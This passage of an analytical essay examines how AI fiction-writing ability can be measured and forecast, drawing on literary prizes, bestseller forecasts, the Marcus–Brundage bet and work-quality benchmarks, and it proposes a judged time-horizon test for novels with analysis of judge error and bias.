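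Only the last two bear on whether models can write fiction. If *Genome Tower* counts as a human story, two of the four winners used AI, and chance would produce two or more about 23% of the time. That figure is too high if many of the other 490 entries also involved only trivial use, since they too would have to be removed from the count of AI-assisted entries. Reclassifying one story over the name of one disease is therefore enough to make a seemingly significant result ordinary. With only four winners, any single reclassification would have a similar effect.

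Entrants also chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those who used it might have been more experienced, or more willing to revise, than those who didn't. Some of the other 1,616 entrants may have used it without declaring it. People discuss the 2026 award because its result was striking, whereas Yu lists only one AI-assisted winner from 2025. Over enough prizes and years, a result with a 4% probability will occur by chance.

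Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, in 2024. Kudan first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, then lowered her estimate to about one page of 143, or 0.7%. She had consulted ChatGPT for an AI character's replies. Calling the book an AI-assisted winner is accurate but gives almost no information about what ChatGPT could do.

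### The best of many attempts

A prize-winning story has usually been selected twice, first by the author from a set of drafts and then by the judges from the entries. A model makes it easy to produce many drafts. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of a model's stories is good enough to win some contest. A person who generates one story has a 0.1% chance of getting a potential winner. With the same model, generating 100 stories raises that chance to about 10%, and generating 1,000 raises it to 63%.

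This works only if the person can recognise the good story among the bad ones. Programs can't yet do this reliably, since crowdworkers only slightly preferred the AI stories that Fein and colleagues' reward model picked as best. A person with better taste contributes much of the result even without writing a sentence, as Shijima's remark about choosing acknowledges. Most winners also edit what they choose.

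Kamome Ashizawa used AI to make 101 stories in three weeks for the 2022 Hoshi award. Only one won, and it was mostly Ashizawa's own writing with a little help from a model. The other hundred were mostly machine-generated. The models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, but the case shows why a model shouldn't get the credit for every story written with its help.

Selection also means that prizes depend on the very best works, while the paired comparisons in expert tests show how typical works compare. Suppose, as an invented example, that quality follows a bell curve for both groups, that human stories vary twice as much as AI stories, and that the average AI story is half a human standard deviation better than the average human one. A random AI story would then beat a random human story about 67% of the time. But if a story had to be three human standard deviations above the human average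 to win, about one human story in 740 would be good enough, and a human story would be several thousand times as likely as an AI story to reach that level.

Real AI stories may have a similar weakness. Russell and colleagues found that they resembled one another in plot and narration more than human stories did, though similar plots needn't mean similar quality. If AI stories are also similar in quality, models could win most tests on single passages for years before they won many prizes. A confirmed prize for a story that a model wrote with little help would therefore provide information that another win in a paired test would not.

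The closest thing to such a result came from China in 2023. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, used 66 rounds of prompting to produce *The Land of Machine Memories* for a science-fiction contest in Jiangsu province. AI generated the title, prose, illustrations and pen name. The organiser had invited Shen to take part and knew the story was AI-generated, but hid this from the judges, as in a proper experiment. The judges gave the story a second prize.

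News reports often called this a national literary prize, which makes it sound more impressive than it was. The contest gave awards to 90 of about 200 entries, or about 45%, and 18 entries shared second prize. The judges evidently thought the story was among the better ones, but a single entry in such a generous contest can't establish how well the model would usually do.

A publisher may care only about a model's best result, since it needs one good manuscript and can discard the rest. But a time horizon depends on how often the model succeeds. A prize-winning story could be a model's second attempt or the best of 2,000, and the model would look far more capable in the first case. Shen reported the number of rounds of prompting, but most winners don't report even that, and nobody keeps a record of the AI-written stories that lost.

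## Forecasts about AI-written books: bestseller lists, bets and panels

A forecast about AI fiction is useful only if someone can later decide whether it came true, using a rule that forecasters call a resolution criterion. For novels, forecasters have used sales, judges' verdicts and the later opinion of other forecasters. Sales are the easiest to look up, and the best-known forecast is about the *New York Times* bestseller list.

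### A bestseller by 2049

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). One was writing a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York ...". Each researcher saw only some of the milestones, and 27 answered this one. Grace's team fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 33 years, in 2049.

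Other publications give different dates for the same survey question. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the survey with its 2022 repeat, gives 2046. This is the median prediction, which can differ from a date taken from averaged curves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, gives the 2016 answer as 2059, but it is unclear why. These dates span 13 years, so 2049 should not be treated as a precise estimate.

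Later surveys moved the date much closer:

| Survey | Even odds of a bestseller | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2049 | Averaged curves from 27 researchers |
| 2019 | 2034 | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| 2022 | 2032 | Median, as Alexander reports it |
| 2023 | 2033 or earlier | Averaged curves from about 250 researchers |

The last two rows use different methods, so they don't show that forecasts stopped moving earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys directly in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. With extreme answers excluded, the average predicted wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by about six years (95% interval 2.4 to 9.7), the largest drop for any task. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

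That comparison covers only the half of researchers who gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave the chance within a fixed number of years, and this wording produced later dates throughout the survey. For a question about machines outperforming people at every task, it raised the time until a 50% chance from 17 years to 34. A forecast that depends this much on wording probably doesn't rest on a detailed view of what AI still lacks.

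The researchers also forecast other milestones poorly. In 2022 they expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, but three judges concluded that a program had already reached that level in 2019. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order. The 2016 respondents thought AI would write a bestseller ten years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems. By 2026 AI systems had proved major theorems, but no AI-written book was publicly known to have made the bestseller list.

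### Could, will and claimed

The surveys asked what AI could do, not what would happen. In the 2022 and 2023 versions, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab wanted to. Newspapers and other publishers often ignored this distinction. The survey question was about a book good enough for the bestseller list, but the World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* described one that "will make it" there.

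Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site that scores predictions for accuracy, have forecast when an AI-written book will reach the New York Times bestseller list. In 2025, the median estimate from 99 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) was 25 October 2029. A yes-or-no version, Metaculus' *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times*, set a deadline of 2030. Its forecast was 65% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The two 2025 figures are consistent, because a median date two months before the deadline implies a probability slightly above 50%. The forecast fell from 65% while models were improving, perhaps because another year had passed without a qualifying book.

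Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, ran a narrower market, *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI*, which covered the list up to the end of 2025 and resolved as "no". The market's creator told traders that an AI had to be publicly credited with writing the book. A book under Al Gore's name would count if Gore announced that an AI had written it, but a book that AI had only edited would not.

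These three wordings can give different answers about the same book:

| Invented case | AI could write one good enough | AI wrote one on the list | Someone credited AI for one on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secretly AI-written novel makes the list | Yes | Yes, but only if discovered | No |
| A star's AI-written novel sells on the star's name | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if the star announces it |
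| A superb AI novel finds no publisher | Yes | No | No |
| A novelist falsely credits AI for a bestseller | No | No | Yes, if people believe it |

The survey wording comes closest to measuring ability, but it is also the hardest to resolve because someone must decide whether an unpublished book would have sold well. Publishers often misjudge this even for their own books. The other two wordings depend on an event anyone can check and on who or what wrote the book, which the author may hide, so a qualifying book could already have been on the list without any forecaster knowing.

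### Fame, disclosure and publishers

The bestseller list ranks a week's sales, so an author's fame or strong marketing can put a book on it before many buyers have read it. An AI novel with a celebrity's name on the cover might make the list years before an equally good one under an unknown name, so forecasters would have to predict publicity as well as writing quality.

Disclosing that a book is AI-written can reduce its sales. The Decoder reports that Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them on Amazon, told reporters, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine". This fits the Villanova study, in which readers liked AI stories more when they thought a person had written them. The best-selling AI-written book may therefore be one that nobody has identified as AI-written.

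Agents and publishers can also keep such a book from reaching shops. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports in *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled a 2027 edition of Thélyson Orélien's novel because of undisclosed AI use. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*. Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts and handwritten notes to prove it. If publishers keep refusing such books, a forecast of "no bestseller before 2030" could come true however good the models become.

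Bestselling authors complain anonymously that large publishers have forced AI tools into their work, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, which summarizes a *Wired* feature. A bestseller could already include passages from a model without anyone calling it AI-written, and none of the three questions has a clear threshold for how much would count.

### Coral Hart's 371 books

The career of Coral Hart, the pseudonym of a South African writer, suggests that AI-drafted novels can sell without becoming famous. *370 books in 20 months* (The Straits Times, 2026), which includes an AFP interview, reports that Hart had published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. One reached Amazon's top 100. Hart estimates total sales of more than a million copies and earnings of more than $1 million in 2026 by October. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels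 She Publishes Every Year*, calculates a pace of about one book every 1.75 days.

The sales figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reports that more than 200 of Hart's novels sold about 50,000 copies in 2025, an average of at most about 250 per title, and that none was a huge hit. To pass a million by October 2026, Hart would have had to sell about 19 times as many copies in ten months as in 2025, unless the total includes the several dozen books Hart wrote earlier without AI. Hart also has a reason to emphasise success. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* points out that the two AI-using novelists in the *Times* article sell courses on the method, and Hart is preparing to launch software for AI authors.

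Even the lower figure shows some demand, since strangers bought tens of thousands of copies. But a bestseller needs many people to buy the same book in the same week, whereas Hart uses market research to write for particular groups of readers. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes Hart's view, from a *Guardian* feature, that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least once a month. A million sales across 371 titles would average about 2,700 each. AI-written books could take a large share of the romance market through many such titles without producing a *New York Times* bestseller.

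Hart's method also makes it hard to say how much of the result comes from the models. Hart chooses the concept and style, describes the characters and outlines the chapters. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other models draft and revise the text, and a human proofreader removes "AI tells" and rewrites some of it. Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it, so the use of AI probably didn't affect most buyers' choices.

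According to the interview, when Hart started, the models could write one paragraph at a time, usually after two or three prompts. By October 2026 they could draft a whole book in one sequence. This suggests that drafting takes much less human effort than it did, although The Straits Times also reports that Hart thinks first drafts are generally not good.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A forecast about the quality of AI-written books needs judges instead of sales figures. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on ten tasks. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

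If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their own amount whatever happens, so they are betting the right to choose where the loser's money goes. Brundage risks control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, which is a fair bet only if he has about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a much lower chance, 17%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

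An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two others, writing legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require expert skill. Another two are converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check and making "Nobel-caliber" discoveries. The last two are creative writing tasks. AI must write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" and "Oscar-caliber screenplays" with "little or no human involvement".

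Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If it fails both writing tasks, it must succeed at all eight others, including the Nobel-caliber discoveries. The outcome may therefore depend on how the judges interpret "caliber".

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has tried it by the deadline, perhaps because it wouldn't have been profitable. This avoids the problem of publishers' policies, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could write a suitable novel without having one to read.

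At DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cost of about $1.32 per 100,000-word book, the $1 million budget would pay for about 750,000 books, but ten weeks of full-time reading would cover only about 60. If a program picked those 60 and a person found one masterpiece among them, the judges would have to decide whether the system can write Pulitzer-caliber books or produced one by luck. The plural "books" suggests that one book wouldn't be enough, but the terms set no success rate.

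No ruling on either writing task had been reported by late 2026, a year before the deadline.

### What "caliber" leaves open

The Pulitzer Prize has no fixed standard for winning. Each year jurors recommend finalists, and a board chooses a winner or gives no prize. In 2012 the board gave no fiction prize, although the jurors had named three finalists. A book that would win in a weak year might not be a finalist in a strong one. "Pulitzer-caliber" could mean as good as a typical winner, as good as the weakest winner, or good enough that a jury wouldn't be embarrassed to choose it.

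Past winners don't provide a fixed standard either. If the test were "as good as *The Goldfinch*", the 2014 winner, an AI novel might easily pass with a judge who shared James Wood's low opinion of the book, but a judge who loved it would demand much more.

Another difficulty with the screenplay task is that Oscar voters can watch the finished film. Judges could compare an unproduced AI screenplay with the scripts of past winners, but those are hard to read without remembering the performances.

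The bet's mathematics task has a more precise criterion than its writing tasks, which have no comparable test. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, which asked AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs. After discussion with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, Marcus and Brundage added a proposed test in which the AI would get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and would have to convert all 20. The judges keep the final say, but forecasters know roughly what success would look like.

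The same difference appears between reading and writing novels. Alongside the bet, Metaculus showed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. Questions about plot mostly have right answers, so two judges should usually agree on whether an AI had passed.

The discretion in the bet is still defensible, because a stricter rule, such as winning an actual Pulitzer, would bring back problems of eligibility and disclosure. Sensible judges could also compare AI novels with past finalists blind, but the bet doesn't require them to. Someone forecasting the result in 2024 had to guess both how good AI novels would be and what unnamed judges would demand of them.

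### Asking what forecasters will think

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 people with strong forecasting records and 1,400 members of the public. One question, for which the institute avoided choosing literary judges, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures.

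Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for the world. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the two scenarios, which panelists had not given.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 80% or 90%. Likewise, a panelist who is barely confident that 30% will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as one who is almost certain.

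A simple calculation shows when the two numbers match. Let *p* be the chance that progress really is rapid. Suppose a share *a* of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it were, and a share *b* would choose it otherwise:

expected share = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

The expected share is sure to equal *p* only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, that is, if the whole panel recognises rapid progress when it happens and nobody reports it when it doesn't. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 6% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.18 plus 0.048, or about 23%. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would give the same answer.

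Critics also objected that the scenario that best matches the world may not have come true in every detail. In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the one the world most closely matches.

The corrected figure is still almost useless as a forecast about novels. The rapid scenario combines literature with software, science and medicine, so many panelists would reasonably choose it if AI were curing cancers in 2030 but writing dull novels. Panelists could also vote without having read an AI novel. A separate question about fiction would fix only the first problem.

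### Rewarding agreement

Forecasters can get feedback sooner through reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed in 2021 for questions that nobody can resolve in time. Each forecaster predicts what another group of skilled forecasters will answer, and scores better the closer the prediction is to that group's median. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the best strategy is to do the same. In an experiment on questions that could be resolved, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

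That result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to fiction. Forecasters can converge on next month's unemployment rate because there is a true answer, and researchers can later check whether they were right. Forecasters judging literary quality might instead converge on a shared prejudice, which no later result would reveal.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they know. An editor who has read an outstanding unpublished AI novel might think there is an 80% chance that AI will write a Pulitzer-caliber book by 2030. But if the editor expects the other group's median to be 30%, the best-scoring answer is 30%. The editor's knowledge would affect the forecast only if other people had it too.

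Members of a resolution council deal with this by agreeing in advance to study a question when the deadline arrives and give their best judgment. Forecasters' scores depend on that judgment. The judges in the Marcus–Brundage bet will effectively be a resolution council.

There is little direct evidence on how well these councils work. Alexander describes a small example in which three judges decided which of the survey milestones AI had reached. They all agreed about poker, where a program had beaten champions, but other milestones were less clear. Alexander lists two of them, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as achieved in one table and not achieved in the next. Pulitzer-caliber prose is harder to judge than speech transcription, so a council may well struggle with it.

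Kaufman's creativity panels give a rough idea of how much the verdict would depend on which council judged the book. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a council of three accepts the top 5% of works. A second council of the same kind would accept a little under half of the first council's choices if its members agreed as well as the writers who rated short stories, and about three in ten if they agreed only as well as the poets who rated haiku. A "yes" from one council would be some evidence that the book was exceptional, but a forecaster could lose a bet that another council would have decided in their favor.

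A larger council would be more consistent, but each added member would have to read the same novels. Naming the members before forecasting begins would take much less work, and forecasters could then study the judges' past reviews and prize decisions.

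## What a time horizon for novels would need

Naming the judges in advance gives forecasters something definite to predict, but a time horizon needs verdicts on works of many lengths, a human baseline at each length, and scores that stay comparable as models improve. Most of the methods covered so far provide only part of this. Two benchmarks of paid work come closer, because people judge each model's work against a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval covers mainly office tasks, while the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers freelance projects such as animations and floor plans.

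| Method | Who judges | Length of work | Scale | Comparable over time? | Cost | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A program | Seconds to days of human time | Absolute | Yes, within one task suite | 2,529 hours of human attempts for the 2025 suite | The model can finish checkable software tasks of that length |
| Kaufman's creativity panel | Ten poets | A haiku | Relative | No | Each poet reads 205 poems twice | Poets prefer these poems to the others in the set |
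| Chakrabarty's 2025 experiment | Trained writers and general readers | Up to 450 words | Relative | Only with the same human passages | $75 per human passage | The model can imitate a known author for a page |
| EQ-Bench | A Claude model | About 700 words | Relative | Only with the same judge and fixed models | About $10 per model | The judge prefers its stories to other models' stories |
| ConStory-Bench | A model that lists errors | 8,000 to 10,000 words | Absolute | Yes, with the same checker | Model fees | The story has few detectable contradictions |
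| Literary prizes | A jury | A story or a novel | Relative | No | Little for researchers | One of an unknown number of attempts impressed a jury |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | People both sides accept | Books and screenplays | Absolute but undefined | No, it gives one verdict | Up to months of deliberation | The judges think AI can write "Pulitzer-caliber" books |
| GDPval | Experts in the same occupation | Seven hours of human time on average | Relative to a professional's work | Yes, with the same human work and standards | Over an hour per comparison | Experts like the model's work as much as a colleague's |
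| Remote Labor Index | Trained evaluators | 11.5 hours of human time (median) | Pass mark set by a professional's work | Yes, with the same human work and standards | Three 11-minute judgments per project | A client would accept the work |

The methods with a fairly stable scale cover only work much shorter than a novel. Prizes and the bet cover novels, but their standards can change with each jury.

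### Benchmarks that use human work as the standard

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to create tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that product with a model's, both unlabelled, and could call a tie. At first the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The top score had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). *GDPval*'s occupations include editors and journalists but not novelists.

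The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has longer projects, some of which took a freelancer more than 100 hours. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers as past work, along with the brief and any files needed. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, as a story can. The best model passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

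The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. When the evaluators compared two models' work and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. When OpenAI showed a sample of GPT-5's losing entries to other experts, they favored the model's work in 23% of their ratings. A fiction panel comparing two competent novels should expect similar disagreement.

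### A design for fiction

An organiser could pay professional writers to write to a brief with a time limit of one, ten, 100 or 1,000 hours. Models would write to the same briefs. A panel would read both works without knowing which one the model wrote, and the model would succeed if the panel preferred its work. The organiser could then plot the success rate against human hours and find where it crosses 50%, as METR does for software.

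The table assumes 30 briefs at each length, 11 judges and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The word counts are guesses.

| Hours paid per work | Likely result | Writing hours for 30 human works | Reading hours to judge one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A page of 450 words | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | A story of 5,000 words | 300 | 220 |
| 100 | A novella of 30,000 words | 3,000 | 1,320 |
| 1,000 | A novel of 90,000 words | 30,000 | 3,960 |

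The human works would take about 33,000 hours to write, or 16 years of full-time work for one person, though the organiser could reuse them for every later model. Buying finished manuscripts, as the Remote Labor Index bought old projects, would be cheaper. But many of the manuscripts for sale would be ones that publishers had turned down, and the writers would have to remember how long each one took.

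Commissioning new work avoids that problem because the organiser can log the hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR has only estimates of the hours for most of its longest tasks, made by the task's creator or someone else who knows the task.

A writer can spend extra hours on more pages or on better ones, so 100 hours could produce a novella or a very polished short story. To separate length from polish, the organiser could also hold the length at 5,000 words and pay some writers for ten hours and others for 100. A model that fell behind only on longer works would probably have trouble sustaining a story. One that also fell behind on the polished short stories would have trouble matching what people achieve by revising.

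The rules would also have to specify how much help each side gets, since novelists usually work with editors. One METR researcher says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon would still need a manager's feedback, because METR has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges. The Remote Labor Index offers a workable precedent for models. It allows up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 or $150 per project, and a second model can criticise drafts until the first improves them. A fiction test could allow the same but forbid a person from picking the best of 100 drafts.

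### What 50% would mean

METR's tasks have fixed pass marks, but in the fiction design a score of 50% would mean that the panel prefers the model's work as often as the professional's. A model that writes dull novels could therefore reach 50% if the novels commissioned from professionals were all dull too.

A horizon exists only if the model does worse relative to people as the works take longer. A second professional of the same standard would score about 50% at every length and so would have no horizon. Nor would a model that was equally good or bad, relative to people, at every length.

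The evidence on whether success falls as tasks get longer is mixed. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly with human time, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon. Models couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

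Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI work from people with experience of the relevant job. When a task took a person ten times as long, the chance that a manager would accept the model's work unedited fell by only 6.6 percentage points, or about two points per doubling. For tasks in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, it fell by about four points per tenfold increase. In METR's units the overall slope is about 0.08, far below METR's cut-off of 0.25. The researchers capped answers at 700 words, so their results can't show how models do on long fiction. They do show how flat the curve can be when people judge open-ended work.

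When success rates vary little with task length, a small improvement in them can greatly increase the time horizon. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks models could do acceptably doubled every 2.7 months. For work better than an average employee's, they estimated that it doubled every 1.6 months, even though the failure rate at that standard took longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8). They therefore prefer to track success rates. If a fiction model won the same share of comparisons at every length, raising that share from 49% to 51% would take it from having no horizon to having an unlimited one.

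Human time may also stop tracking difficulty partway along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose across METR's tasks of two to 30 minutes, and they warn that there is no reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the existing pattern. Time is unlikely to track difficulty for novels, since the time spent on a famous book is a poor guide to its quality. The organiser should therefore test the three shorter lengths first, which would take about 3,300 hours of writing and 1,560 hours of reading. If models did no worse on 100-hour pieces than on one-hour pieces, commissioning 30 novels to find a horizon would make little sense.

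### Judges who pick the worse book

Without an answer key, the "better" of two works has to mean the one that most of the intended readers would prefer if they all read both. If two judges each pick the better work 65% of the time and make independent errors, they will agree 54.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.09. The general readers in Chakrabarty's 2025 experiment agreed about this closely on quality. The expert writers agreed much more closely on passages from fine-tuned models, with a kappa of 0.67. That would imply that each expert was right about 91% of the time, if none of their agreement came from tastes that other readers lack.

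If the model's true success rate is *p*, the judge correctly prefers the model's work in 65% of the cases where it is better, and wrongly prefers it in 35% of the cases where it is worse:

observed success = 0.65*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.35 + 0.30*p*

This is a special case of a formula that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies to model judges. The table shows its effect on the results for one judge and for majority votes by judges with independent errors.

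| True success rate | One judge (right 65% of the time) | Five judges (right 76%) | Eleven judges (right 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 76% | 85% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 41% | 34% | 29% |
| 0% | 35% | 24% | 15% |

With one judge, even a model that always wrote the better work would appear to succeed only 65% of the time, so no 80% horizon would exist. The 50% horizon would still exist, because the judge's mistakes cancel out at that point, but it would be much harder to locate. If true success falls by ten points each time the length doubles, observed success falls by only three. In METR's units, the slope drops from about 0.4 to about 0.12, again below METR's threshold of 0.25.

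Judge error might also help explain the flat curve in the worker ratings. Mertens and colleagues found a slope a quarter as steep as the one they calculated from METR's original data. Judges who were right 65% of the time would flatten METR's slope almost as much, to about 30% of its original steepness. But the researchers think such noise is unlikely to have biased their estimates much, and they suspect the difference comes from the tasks.

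A small bias in the judge distorts the estimated horizon more than random error does. Suppose the judge favors AI style, which adds six points to observed success at every length. Observed success falls by three points each time length doubles, so it would cross 50% two doublings later. A true horizon of 40 hours would appear to be 160 hours, and a six-point bias against AI style would make it appear to be 10 hours.

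Blind reading doesn't rule out such a bias, because judges may recognise a model's habits. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work they were testing. Judges of a novel would have hundreds of pages in which to notice such habits.

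### Correcting the scores

If the organiser knew the judge's error rates, they could reverse the formula by subtracting 0.35 from the observed rate and dividing the result by 0.30. An observed 53% would become 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a similar correction for model judges, with error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. Fiction has no correct labels, but the verdicts of a much larger panel on a few dozen pairs might be an adequate substitute.

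Dividing by 0.30 also multiplies the random error by more than three. With 30 pairs, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and the correction widens that to 60 points, which leaves no useful information. In tests on real data, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the intervals from this correction too wide to be useful. Other corrections gave narrower intervals, but Fiedler points out that a poor judge makes every estimate less trustworthy.

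A judge may also make different errors with different models. Fiedler scores a judge by adding its accuracy on right answers to its accuracy on wrong ones and subtracting 1, so that a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, one model judge scored 0.38 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 with Gemma 3's. Applying the same correction to two models can reverse which of them appears better.

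The Center for AI Safety ran into the same difficulty when it built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until its pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%, and it passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while they passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. So the organiser of a fiction test couldn't assume that a judge's errors measured on 2026 novels would be the same on novels from 2028.

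### The price of a better panel

Using more judges is safer than applying a correction. A majority of 11 independent judges would be right 85% of the time, and observed success would fall by seven points per doubling instead of three. But every judge has to read both books in each pair. At six hours a novel, judging 30 pairs with 11 judges takes 60 × 6 × 11 = 3,960 hours for one model. At the roughly $15 an hour that Chakrabarty's general readers earned, that would cost about $59,000. Testing a second model would take half as many hours if the same judges still remembered the human novels.

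That would take many hours of evaluators' time, but it is not impossible. OpenAI's experts made nine comparisons for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model, and the average comparison took over an hour. The Remote Labor Index takes much less time, about 130 hours per model for its 230 private projects, because an evaluator can often reject a corrupted file or an eight-second video at once. Judging excerpts from the novels would also save time, but it would leave out whatever depends on the rest of the book.

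Even 3,960 hours would give only a rough estimate of the horizon. The margin of error for 30 pairs is 18 points, which at a slope of seven points per doubling equals about two and a half doublings. The novels alone would therefore locate the horizon only to within a factor of six either way. Results from the shorter works would narrow this range if success fell steadily with length.

### When judges share a taste

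The 85% figure holds only if judges make their mistakes on different pairs, so that the others can outvote them. People recruited from one writing programme or one online forum probably share some tastes that the intended readers lack. Suppose that on one pair in five, such a taste leads each judge to pick the wrong book 80% of the time, and that on the other pairs each judge is right 76% of the time. Each judge is still right 65% of the time overall, but the majority vote of 11 judges is right only 78% of the time, and no panel, however large, could exceed 80%.

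A larger panel also does little to correct for a liking for AI style that the judges share. If each of 11 judges has the six-point bias from the earlier example, the horizon is still off by a factor of nearly three, compared with four for a single judge.

The organiser could recruit judges from several groups, such as novelists, booksellers and people who read a thriller a week, and report each group's results separately. Hirota and colleagues warn that pooled scores can hide consistent differences between judges. Thriller readers might rate a model's novels as equal to human ones years before novelists did, and a horizon averaged across the two groups would not be accurate for either.

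### Anchor works and changing fashions

A model's success rate also depends on the quality of the human works it is compared with, so the organiser should compare every later model with the same human works, which would serve as anchor works. The Remote Labor Index does this by fixing the human baseline at an Elo rating of 1,000.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. It lacked such an anchor when Brand and Burnham described it, because a model judge compared the models' products only with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol, but an employer can't tell from that gap whether either model is good enough.

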